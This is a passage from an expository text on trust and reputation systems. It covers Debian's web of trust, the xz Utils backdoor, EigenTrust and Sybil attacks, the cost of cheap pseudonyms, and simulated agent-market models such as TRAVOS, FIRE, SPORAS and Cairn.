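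In December 2025 the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything actually uses the "cobweb of trust" or whether people just assume the key they have is good. One reply suggested Debian, and Funk (2025) added the Linux kernel.

### Debian's keyring

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. Its members can upload software without supervision, and millions of computers will run it, so the project needs strong evidence of who sent each upload. Members sign their work with OpenPGP keys. Debian's *Key consistency checks* normally requires an applicant's key to have signatures from two existing members, although endorsements from members can replace these signatures. The project sometimes accepts pseudonyms. Debian tells members not to sign the key of anyone they have not met face to face.

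Debian's web of trust works because its members meet. *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* (Wolf and Quiroga, 2018) reports that key-signing parties at Debian's annual conferences drew between 65 and 282 people from 2006 to 2017. Wolf and Quiroga call the system "curated" because a small team, to which Wolf belongs, maintains the official keyring of roughly 1,500 keys. Members vouch for one another's identity, but a central list determines which keys can upload software. They consider a web of trust insufficient for Debian on its own, but also think a hierarchy of authorities would not suit such a flat organisation.

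People at key-signing parties did not always check identities carefully. At one in 2006, a well-known developer presented an official-looking identity document from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a real state. More than 150 people were checking one another in two long lines, and each gave the documents only a cursory look and relied on everyone else to be thorough. Three signatures from such a party are therefore far from independent. Debian then replaced the lines with longer individual conversations, which produced fewer but more meaningful signatures.

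Debian also had trouble replacing weak keys in its web of trust. In 2009 close to 90% of its keys were 1,024 bits long, which experts no longer considered safe. Some of the best-connected members switched first, and inactive members did not sign their new keys, so the keyring gradually split into two loosely linked groups. This was a worse result than the removal tests of Ulrich and colleagues would suggest. The migration ended only because the project announced in July 2014 that it would drop short keys the following January. This cut off 252 developers, about a quarter of the project, though Wolf and Quiroga think most had already drifted away. The kernel developers face a similar problem because GnuPG now treats SHA-1, an algorithm behind older signatures, as insecure, as Kleine-König notes in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*.

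The strongest argument for signing between peers comes from the Linux kernel project. After intruders compromised its main servers in 2011, its administrators adopted the principle of trusting the developers and assuming that any server may be compromised, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* describes. An intruder who controls a server can alter its files but cannot sign them with a developer's key. By contrast, control of DigiNotar's servers in the same year was enough to let intruders issue certificates in Google's name.

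### The xz Utils backdoor

This principle offers no protection when the developer is the attacker. xz Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. For years Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how somebody using the name Jia Tan took it over.

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and followed it with further useful work. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to hand it over. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented both people. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and began publishing releases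 in March 2023.

The release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that would let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that part of it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, where other developers might have noticed it. Debian added the release to its development version within two days. Signatures did not help because the attacker clearly had the project's signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in the mailing-list discussion of Freund's message. Freund discovered the backdoor about a month after the release, while investigating why remote logins had slowed from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. By then, few systems had installed it other than those running test versions.

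A reputation system would probably have failed in the same way. If Jia Tan had made 200 good changes and no bad ones, the formula given earlier, (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), would have given a score of 0.995. An honest contributor with the same record would get the same score under any formula based only on past conduct. The backdoor would not have lowered the score until somebody found it, and one bad rating would then have reduced the score only to 0.990. Giving more weight to serious failures would have helped only after the attack. The invented complainers also resemble a Sybil attack, since one attacker seems to have posed as several independent people.

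The comparison is limited because xz had no reputation score and no group of raters. Collin, an exhausted volunteer, made the decision alone, and the complainers made it hard for him to carry on by himself more than they vouched for Jia Tan's honesty. His opinion of the patches was also reasonable, since the early ones were good. A second maintainer with time to inspect each release might have stopped the attack, but a more accurate reputation formula would not have given the project another maintainer.

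The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel project, has responded by looking for better evidence of who developers are. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* reports that the foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, cited xz in 2024 when he asked for a way for developers to prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. In October 2026, *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) proposed such proofs for the kernel's web of trust. The proofs would make it harder to invent complainers, but a patient attacker who is a real person, or a government that can issue genuine passports, could still obtain them.

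## EigenTrust and the problem of false identities

Suppose Alder invents fifty customers and has each of them praise it. Under the simple formula given earlier, it scores 0.98 and overtakes Birch, which earned its 0.89 from a hundred real bookings. A system could require proof that every customer is a real person, as the Linux Foundation hopes to do for developers. Or it could weight each rating by the rater's reputation, so that praise from unknown customers counts for little. This is difficult because the raters' reputations also come from ratings.

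EigenTrust, an algorithm from 2003, resolves this circularity with linear algebra. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) describes its design for file-sharing networks, in which users' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another. Attackers on these networks answered almost any request with a decoy file. They could make unlimited decoys, so it made more sense to identify bad peers than bad files. EigenTrust gives each peer a global score, which the peers compute among themselves without a central server.

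### From local ratings to a global score

Each peer *i* starts from its own experience of each peer *j*, the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones, written *s*ᵢⱼ. It sets negative values to zero and divides by the total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

Every peer therefore has one unit of trust to hand out, and attackers gain nothing by giving one another enormous ratings. The drawback is that a zero can mean either that *i* has never dealt with *j* or that *j* cheated *i*.

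To learn about a peer *k* it has never met, *i* can ask the peers it has dealt with and weight each answer by its trust in the source:

$$t_{ik} = \sum_j c_{ij}\,c_{jk}$$

If *C* is the table of all the *c* values, this amounts to multiplying *i*'s own ratings by *C*ᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying again brings in the opinions of friends' friends. After enough rounds, every peer normally arrives at the same list of scores, wherever it started. This list is called the principal eigenvector, which gives the algorithm its name. A peer's score is also the share of time a walker would spend there if it moved from peer to peer, picking each next peer in proportion to the current peer's ratings.

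If a group of colluders rate only one another, a walker who enters the group never leaves. EigenTrust therefore makes the walker jump out at random:

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T}t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

Here *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of scores after *k* rounds and *a* is the chance of a jump. The list *p* divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers, which somebody chose in advance. If a peer has no positive ratings to report, EigenTrust treats it as dividing its trust according to *p*.

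Four peers are enough to show the effect. A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to M1, perhaps because M1 once sent it a good file. B gives all its trust to A. M1 and M2 are colluders and give all theirs to each other. With *a* = 0, a tenth of the trust at A leaks to M1 in each round and none comes back, so M1 and M2 end up with all of it. With *a* = 0.2 and A pre-trusted, the final scores must satisfy

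$$t_A = 0.8\,t_B + 0.2,\quad t_B = 0.72\,t_A,\quad t_{M1} = 0.08\,t_A + 0.8\,t_{M2},\quad t_{M2} = 0.8\,t_{M1}$$

The solution is about 0.47 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.10 for M1 and 0.08 for M2. With the same ratings, other choices of *p* give very different results.

| Pre-trusted peers (*a* = 0.2) | A | B | M1 and M2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| All four equally | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
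| A and M1 equally | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only A is pre-trusted, the colluders cannot raise their total trust by inventing more identities. Their total is (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust that A passes to M1. Here that total is 4 × 0.047, or 0.19, however many identities share it. When everyone is pre-trusted equally, each new identity gets its own share of *p*, so adding 98 more would cut the joint share of A and B from about 42% to under 2%.

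M1 still gains individually from having an accomplice. If it were alone and rated nobody, it would score 0.04 instead of 0.10. Raising *a* to 0.5 would cut the colluders' total to 6%, but the scores would then depend more on the choice of *p* and less on the peers' experience.

EigenTrust therefore spreads the computation over all the peers, but its resistance to collusion depends on a trust anchor that somebody has to choose for everyone. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a very small number of peers, such as the network's designers, and warn that none of them must belong to a colluding group, but leave open how to choose them. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, conclude that EigenTrust "cannot be regarded as fully distributed". The list *p* has much the same role as a browser's root store, and whoever writes it has similar power.

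### The file-sharing simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated networks. One experiment had 60 ordinary good peers, three pre-trusted peers, and a group of malicious peers that made up between 0% and 70% of the total. The malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers to receive as many requests as possible. Good peers mistakenly sent a bad file 5% of the time. A downloader usually chose among the peers that responded with probability proportional to their scores, but 10% of the time it chose a peer with a score of zero, to give newcomers a chance.

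When 40% of the peers were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were bad, close to the 5% that honest mistakes alone would cause. The pre-trusted peers were essential to this result, because without them collusion raised the attackers' scores considerably.

Attackers did more damage when they sent some good files. In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers, they did best by sending good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They needed fewer good uploads when they divided the work. Some acted as spies, sending only good files and using the reputation they earned to recommend accomplices who sent only bad ones. To cause 5,000 bad downloads this way, the attackers needed about 400 good uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good and bad files.

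The spies succeed because EigenTrust assumes that a peer with good files also gives honest ratings. GnuPG's separate owner-trust ratings avoid this assumption, but few people want to assign them.

Scores also affected how traffic was distributed. In a test with 20 good peers and no attackers, always downloading from the highest-scoring peer led to one peer handling almost every request it could answer. That peer was different in each run, so its position came from early luck rather than quality. This is the feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues describe. Choosing peers with probability proportional to their scores reduced the busiest peer's share to 8%, with no loss of protection against bad files.

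EigenTrust does not handle a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads and otherwise behaves well, much as Jia Tan did with xz. It is also vulnerable to an attacker who creates thousands of names, sends one bad file under each and then abandons the name. Every new name starts with zero trust, so the false names compete with honest ones for the 10% of choices reserved for newcomers. If there are 1,000 false newcomers and five honest ones, the honest ones together get about 0.05% of all choices, so they can rarely build a reputation.

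False names also threaten the computation. A peer could lie about its own score, so EigenTrust assigns several other peers to calculate it and takes a majority vote. According to Kamvar and colleagues, a group with over 40% of the network could influence these votes, but their simulations assumed that the peers calculated every score correctly. They thought such a large group was unlikely unless one attacker was behind it. To guard against that, they proposed making each applicant solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading distorted text in an image, though programs can now do this.

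### Douceur's argument for an authority

A Sybil attack works against any procedure that counts identities, including a majority vote. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a program can establish that two remote parties it has never met are distinct if no authority vouches for them. The paper's model makes this easier than it would be in practice by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and the cryptography works.

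Two strangers can then prove they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. Douceur proved four limits on such tests.

- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest party that the system admits can pass as ρ parties. If a puzzle is easy enough for a cheap phone, someone who rents a thousand times as much computing power gets a thousand names.
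- **Tests at different times.** If the program does not test all identities at once, an attacker can reuse the same resources for one name after another, without limit.
- **Vouching.** Suppose the program accepts anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. A group of attackers can then create unlimited names if it has at least *q* members, or if its combined resources equal those of *q* minimal parties plus one for each member.
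- **Uncoordinated testers.** If the honest parties test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can get one name for every *q* honest parties. With 300 honest parties and *q* = 3, that is 100 names.

An open system without an authority would therefore need participants to have nearly equal resources, everyone to run their tests at the same time, and each newcomer to have more participants vouching for it than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

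Some systems that seem to have no authority rely on a hidden one. A storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses depended on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of those addresses. Another system used keys built into hardware, so it depended on the company behind the hardware. Designers who overlook such a dependence may lose their protection without noticing. Douceur's example is a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses that would have removed much of the central allocation the storage network relied on.

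This is the best theoretical argument for certifying identities centrally, and it applies wherever a system averages ratings or counts votes. It has no bearing on who should compute the scores. It also does not apply to a relying party that ignores strangers' opinions, as Ines does with PGP keys, or to one that has met its contacts in person, a possibility the model excludes.

The authority must also give each party only one identity, which is harder than signing certificates. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this. In practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive and slow in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Web certificates fall far short of the one-identity requirement because a web authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. Alder can register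 fifty names and get a valid certificate for each. Most peer-to-peer networks lack even that check, and *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes their vulnerability to the lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

### Why a score needs a point of view

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no formula in a large class, the symmetric scoring formulas, is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A formula is sybilproof if attackers cannot benefit from creating false names. To define symmetry, Cheng and Friedman represent ratings as a graph, in which each party is a point and each rating is a weighted arrow from one party to another. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the shape of this graph, so that relabelling the parties leaves each party's score unchanged.

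The proof works by copying the graph. Suppose a network has 100 parties, with Birch scoring highest and Alder lowest. Alder creates 100 false identities and has them rate one another exactly as the real parties do. The two networks now have the same structure, so a symmetric formula must give the false Birch the same score as the real one. Alder, who scored lowest, now controls an identity that ties for first, although no honest party has changed its ratings.

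Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) gives a stronger version, in which no symmetric formula can protect its rankings even if the attacker can add only one identity. This covers PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, which works like EigenTrust with all pages pre-trusted equally. In the four-peer example, extra identities helped the attacker when all peers were pre-trusted equally.

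The copying trick fails once the formula has a fixed starting point. If the booking agent measures trust outward from itself, the calculation starts in the real network. No chain of ratings leads from the booking agent to the false Birch, which therefore scores zero. Making A pre-trusted has the same effect in EigenTrust, except that trust is then measured from A for everyone.

One formula of this kind treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the rating. A party's score is the maximum flow from the evaluator to that party. Alder's false identities can receive only what flows through Alder, so none of them can score higher than Alder did. Loiseau calls this value-sybilproof but says maximum flow is not rank-sybilproof, meaning that an attacker may still overtake somebody in the ranking. Stannat and colleagues say maximum flow is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof.

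A small example supports Loiseau, if the attacker may also withdraw its own ratings. Suppose the evaluator gives Alder 2 and Birch 1, and Alder gives Birch 2. Birch then scores 3 and Alder 2. If Alder withdraws its rating, Birch falls to 1 and Alder moves ahead with its own score unchanged. PathRank avoids this problem because it ranks parties by the length of the shortest path from the evaluator, so anyone whose shortest path runs through Alder already ranks below Alder.

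A sybilproof ranking may not limit an attacker's total profit. With maximum flow, Alder could create a hundred identities that each have the same score as Alder. If the booking agent will pay any supplier with that score up to $2,000 in advance, it could lose $200,000 to Alder instead of $2,000. Stannat and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, which maximum flow fails. The test divides the total reputation of all the attacker's identities by what the attacker earned through honest work, and requires this ratio to stay finite however many identities the attacker creates.

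These results favour local scoring because they show that ratings alone cannot support a global score when anyone can create new identities at will. A central operator can still support one by choosing the starting point for everyone, or by verifying identities so that nobody can copy the network. A drawback of local scoring is that an agent with few contacts will give most honest suppliers a score of zero. If M1 ran EigenTrust with itself as the only pre-trusted peer, it would never learn that A and B exist.

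### The cost of distrusting newcomers

A cheat that can get new names for free can whitewash, or start again under a new name, instead of inflating its score. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a woman who invented an eating disorder to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to others.

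EigenTrust removes the incentive to whitewash by giving known cheats and newcomers the same score, zero. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and Friedman and Resnick worked out how large that disadvantage must be in a simple model of a market. In each period, every player meets a random partner, and the two choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see every name's full record, but anyone can take a new name for free.

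If names were permanent, the players could sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who had just broken the rules. When players can change names freely, a veteran can cheat, gain 1 more than by cooperating, and return as a newcomer. To prevent this, veterans have to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats with probability *q*.

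The necessary *q* follows from comparing the two positions. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and then loses 2, compared with cooperation, with probability *q*. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and then gains an extra 1 with probability *q*. In any period, being a veteran is therefore worth *q*(2 − α) more than being a newcomer. A cheat gains 1 now and loses this advantage in the next period if it is still in the market, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating does not pay if

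$$q \ge \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

Each time a newcomer pays dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1, so the market as a whole loses 1. With the smallest sufficient *q*, the average payoff per period falls from 1 to

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

| Average stay in the market | How often veterans cheat newcomers | Loss to the market |
|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 51% | 0.5% |
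| 10 periods | 58% | 5.3% |
| 5 periods | 69% | 11.1% |

Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better if α is below 0.3, the population is large, and players occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, the players could welcome newcomers and distrust them only after somebody had cheated. But in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so the distrust would never end.

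The loss is modest when parties stay for a long time but grows quickly with turnover. That matters for software agents, which may exist for only a few transactions. Friedman and Resnick find that dues are less wasteful when they transfer value from newcomers to veterans than when they restrict newcomers to small deals. In their model, it would be better for Alder to offer the firm a discount on all eight rooms than for the firm to try a single room first. However, the model is about deterring suppliers who care about future business. If Alder plans to disappear with the money, a discount does little to protect the firm, while a small first order limits its loss.

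An entry fee can replace the dues, and it wastes nothing if it only transfers money between participants, but it works badly when they differ in wealth. Suppose participants stay for ten periods on average, so membership is worth about 10 to each, and rich participants care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. The fee then has to be at least about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and paying again to rejoin, but no poor participant would pay more than 10.

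Friedman and Resnick therefore propose "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary gives each person a single name for each market, without learning which name it is. To get one, a person

1. creates a new pair of keys, whose public half will be the name;
2. disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number;
3. sends it to the intermediary in a request signed with the key for their real identity;
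4. receives it back with the intermediary's signature, if they have not had a name for this market before; and
5. removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the public key.

The intermediary knows who has a name but cannot tell which name belongs to whom, unless it notices a name appearing just after somebody requested one. Members can still trade under ordinary free names, but others will cheat anyone who does. Honest newcomers no longer have to pay dues, and full cooperation is stable again.

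Unlike Douceur's argument, this model allows an open market to work without an authority, though with a loss that depends on turnover. Removing that loss requires an issuer with a narrow task. The issuer does not rate anyone, decide whom to admit or hold any record of what people do in the market. It does need a reliable way to establish who people are, which the model assumes it has. The model also assumes that the public record of each name is accurate, so it covers whitewashing but not the fifty false customers who praise Alder.

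### Deposits, proofs of personhood and social graphs

Designers who want to avoid a full identity authority have three main alternatives. One is stake, a deposit that a participant loses if it misbehaves. If a market required a $100 deposit for each customer account, Alder's fifty false customers would tie up $5,000. But Alder gets the money back if nobody catches it. Borrowing $5,000 for a month at 5% annual interest costs about $21, much less than one stolen payment of $1,900. A stake therefore deters fraud only if someone reliably detects it and takes the deposit. Friedman and Resnick note that forfeiting a bond requires a central authority to judge the misconduct, while an entry fee does not. Douceur's first limit also applies to stake, since a party with a thousand times as much money can afford a thousand times as many names.

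Proof of personhood replaces money with something that everyone has in equal amounts. Ford and Strauss argue that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online persona. Everyone has exactly one body, so nobody can attend two parties if they all take place at the same time. The scheme therefore meets Douceur's conditions of equal resources and simultaneous testing surprisingly well.

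The organisers must still be honest, and people can sell or lend their personas. If Alder paid fifty people for praise, they would all pass the test. A person can also run many agents, so a market for agents would have to count the people behind them, much as Reid and colleagues propose. Ratings alone give no such protection to a registry such as ERC-8004, where anyone can rate an AI agent.

Social-graph defences allow for attackers who can create unlimited false identities, but depend on honest people's trust being hard to win. The false identities may be densely connected to one another, but only a few links join them to everyone else. A program that starts from a known honest party can look for this bottleneck or limit how much trust passes through it. In the four-peer example, the colluders' total depends on how much trust A gives M1, not on the number of colluders. If M1 earned 0.3 of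 A's trust instead of 0.1, the colluders' share would rise from 19% to 43%. The defence is weak wherever honest parties rate strangers generously or attackers are patient enough to earn good ratings first.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, limit, rather than eliminate, what an attacker can gain from false identities by making trust decay as it passes through the network. They see a trade-off between making a reputation system work for many purposes, running it without a trusted party, and making it resist Sybil attacks. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, similarly limits the damage that each malicious user can do, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have different preferences. But a limit per user protects a market only if new identities are hard to create. If each false identity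 can cost the market up to $50, an attacker with a thousand of them can cost it $50,000.

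## Central and local trust scores in simulated agent societies

In a large market, any one agent has very little evidence about the others. Suppose there are a million agents and each has dealt with 100 others. If the booking agent meets one of them at random, there is a 0.01% chance that it has dealt with that agent before. If it asks its 100 past partners, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them has. If those partners each ask 100 partners of their own, the chance rises to about 63%, but one booking then takes about 10,000 enquiries. A central service that collected every rating would already hold about 100 reports on the same agent.

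Real trade is less random, since an agent that books travel, for example, deals mostly with travel suppliers. An agent will therefore know more of its counterparts than random pairing would imply, but it will still depend heavily on other agents' reports. Researchers have tested ways to combine these reports in simulated markets, where the experimenter sets each agent's true reliability and can compare it with the trust scores.

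### The Beta score

The formula (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), for *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, comes from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002). It initially assumes that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each outcome then makes some rates more probable and others less so, giving a Beta distribution whose mean is the score. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. This is lower than the raw success rate of 0.875 because the formula in effect adds one success and one failure to every record.

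The score alone does not show how much evidence it is based on. A supplier with three good outcomes out of three also scores 0.8, and so does one with 79 out of 98, but the curve is much narrower for the second supplier. The probability that the true success rate is within 0.1 of the score is about 42% for the first supplier and 99% for the second.

Suppliers can also change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor whenever a new rating arrives. Suppose a supplier gets 25 good ratings and then only bad ones. Its score falls below 0.5 after 26 bad ratings without forgetting, but after only seven with a factor of 0.9. But with this factor *r* can never exceed 10, so even a perfect supplier cannot score above 0.92.

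In the version Jøsang and Ismail describe, a central service collects the ratings and weights each by the rater's reputation, so a rater with no record has no influence. Like EigenTrust, this method assumes that good traders are also honest reporters.

### How TRAVOS discounts unreliable witnesses

TRAVOS, a local model by Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), does not make that assumption. An agent first uses its own dealings to compute a Beta score and the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of that score. It asks witnesses only if this probability is below a chosen minimum. With a margin of 0.1 and a minimum of 95%, the agent would ask about the supplier with three good outcomes but not about the one with 98 ratings.

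The agent then judges each witness by what happened after the witness's earlier reports. Suppose a peer called Cedar gives Alder a score of 0.9. The booking agent looks up earlier cases in which Cedar reported a score between 0.8 and 1 and the booking agent went on to deal with the supplier itself. From those outcomes it forms another Beta distribution. The share of this distribution that lies between 0.8 and 1 is Cedar's accuracy, ρ, and the agent uses it to pull Cedar's score toward the neutral value:

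$$\text{adjusted score} = 0.5 + \rho\,(\text{reported score} - 0.5)$$

| Outcomes after Cedar's similar reports | Accuracy ρ | Adjusted score for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 10 good out of 10 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 5 good out of 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

TRAVOS also reduces the amount of evidence a doubtful report can carry. Otherwise a liar could sway a score by claiming a huge number of dealings. In one example from Teacy and colleagues, a supplier's score drops from 0.66 to 0.51 when a single witness reports 5,000 good and 5,000 bad outcomes.

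Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 witnesses and 101 suppliers, whose success rates ran from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point. Lying witnesses reported the reverse of the true rate, so 0.9 became 0.1. The study compared TRAVOS with a later version of the Beta system, which discards reports that differ greatly from the majority. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's errors shrank as the agent gained experience with the witnesses, while the Beta system's errors stayed the same. When all 20 lied, both models did worse than guessing 0.5 for every supplier, which would give an average error of about 0.25, but TRAVOS's errors were smaller than the Beta system's.

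Learning which witnesses to trust takes time, however. When half the witnesses lied and an agent had only ten past dealings with each, using their reports made it do worse for a while than relying on its own experience alone. With 20 past dealings, it no longer did worse. In a market of a million agents, an agent will rarely deal with the same witness 20 times, so TRAVOS suits agents that have a regular circle of peers. A central service could learn sooner by checking Cedar's reports against many customers' experiences, but it would have to rely on those customers to report honestly.

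*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between doing good work and giving honest reports. In its design, each language-model agent keeps one rating of a peer's work and another of that peer's reliability as a witness, and there is no global judge.

### FIRE's four kinds of evidence

FIRE, another local model, addresses the shortage of evidence by drawing on more sources. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, combine four:

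- the agent's own experience;
- rules about roles, such as expecting honesty from agents with the same owner;
- reports from witnesses, whom the agent finds by asking acquaintances, who either answer or name somebody likelier to know;
- signed references that the rated agent collects from past customers and shows to new ones.

References are available at a first meeting and require no search. Birch could ask each customer to sign a rating and then show the ratings to the booking agent. But Birch will show only its best ones, so FIRE gives references the lowest weight.

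All ratings run from −1 to +1. FIRE averages the four sources, weighting each by its importance times its reliability. The default importance is 2 for experience and for role rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. Reliability is 0.5 for a single fresh rating, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three, and it is lower if the ratings disagree or are old. Suppose Alder presents three perfect references, but the booking agent has just had one poor experience with it, rated −0.5. The result is

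$$\frac{2(0.5)(-0.5) + 0.5(0.875)(1)}{2(0.5)+0.5(0.875)} \approx -0.04$$

One bad booking therefore cancels out three glowing references. Without it, the references alone would have given Alder a perfect +1.

### FIRE against a central score

Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with SPORAS, a central model that gives each user one score for everyone to see. Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, designed SPORAS for online marketplaces. Scores run from 0 to 3,000, and newcomers start at 0. Nobody can fall below a newcomer, so there is no gain from whitewashing. After a rating *W*, between 0.1 and 1, a user's score *R* becomes

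$$R + \frac{1}{\theta}\,\Phi(R)\,R_{\text{rater}}\left(W - \frac{R}{3000}\right)$$

Here θ sets how many recent ratings effectively count, and Φ slows changes for users with very high scores. The last bracket is the difference between the actual rating and the rating expected from the current score. If θ is 10, a user with 1,500 points who gets the worst rating loses about 119 points when the rater has 3,000 points, but only 12 when the rater has 300.

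The test market contained 100 suppliers: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Huynh and colleagues placed them at random on a sphere, along with 500 customers using each trust model and 500 who chose suppliers at random. Customers could choose only from suppliers near them. Each transaction gave the customer between −10 and 10 units of benefit. Customers sometimes tried an unknown supplier instead of the best one they knew, and did so less often as they learned.

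In an unchanging market, SPORAS did slightly better than FIRE on the first transaction. FIRE led from the second onward, and by the tenth its customers gained 5.5 units per transaction, compared with 3.6 under SPORAS. After 20 rounds, FIRE used about four ratings for each assessment, while SPORAS used about 28.

| Change in the market | FIRE | SPORAS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% of suppliers replaced each round | About 6 units | Slightly affected |
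| Up to 5% of customers replaced each round | Slightly lower, but still ahead | Little affected |
| Each supplier has a 2% chance per round of changing type | About 4 units | No better than choosing at random |
| All kinds of change at once | 4 to 5 units | No better than choosing at random |

Central storage helped when customers joined and left, because a new customer could use all the information SPORAS had gathered. SPORAS did badly when suppliers changed their behaviour, because its score was slow to reflect the change. FIRE, by contrast, halves the weight of a rating every five rounds.

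The test favours computing scores separately for each customer, but it does not show that the ratings must be stored locally. In this market, the quality of a supplier's service falls with distance once a customer is outside the supplier's normal range. Two honest customers can therefore have different experiences of the same supplier, and a single global score is bound to be wrong for at least one of them. FIRE gives most weight to the customer's own experience, which already reflects the distance. A central service could also change the speed of forgetting.

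Zacharia and Maes had designed such a central system in their other model, Histos. It stores everyone's ratings but computes a supplier's score by following chains of ratings outward from the customer who asks. If no chain reaches the supplier, Histos uses SPORAS instead.

Huynh and colleagues also assumed that all witnesses and references were honest. Under that assumption, customers who had references gained close to 6 units per dealing after eight dealings, while those with only witnesses and their own experience reached 2.6 after ten. But Alder's fifty invented customers could sign references too, and FIRE had no defence against them.

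Later studies tested how FIRE performs under turnover. *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (2024) compared it with a model in which suppliers decide whether they can do a job. As the maximum turnover of suppliers rose from 2% to 10% per round, FIRE's benefit fell by one unit and the other model's fell by four, because each new supplier in that model had to learn its own abilities from scratch. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that when many witnesses leave, FIRE has to rely mainly on references. Evidence held only by the agent that stored it is lost when that agent leaves.

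### Cairn, a central service with many raters

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a service that keeps such evidence in one place (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Agents use Cairn to look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them, and rate them afterwards. Cairn stores the ratings in an append-only log and computes one main score from them. It also returns the underlying ratings and the raters' written reasons, so each agent can use the central evidence to reach its own judgement.

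Cairn's score is a Beta score with two changes. Old evidence fades, with half of it gone after three days, and the score stays close to 0.5 until there is enough evidence. For a new rating *s* between 0 and 1, with weight *w*, after a gap of Δ*t* days, Cairn updates two totals that both start at 1:

$$\alpha \leftarrow 1+(\alpha-1)\,2^{-\Delta t/3}+ws,\qquad \beta \leftarrow 1+(\beta-1)\,2^{-\Delta t/3}+w(1-s)$$

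It then calculates a mean μ, an amount of evidence *n* and a confidence *c*:

$$\mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\quad n=\alpha+\beta-2,\quad c=\frac{n}{n+3},\quad \text{score}=c\,\mu+(1-c)\,\tfrac12$$

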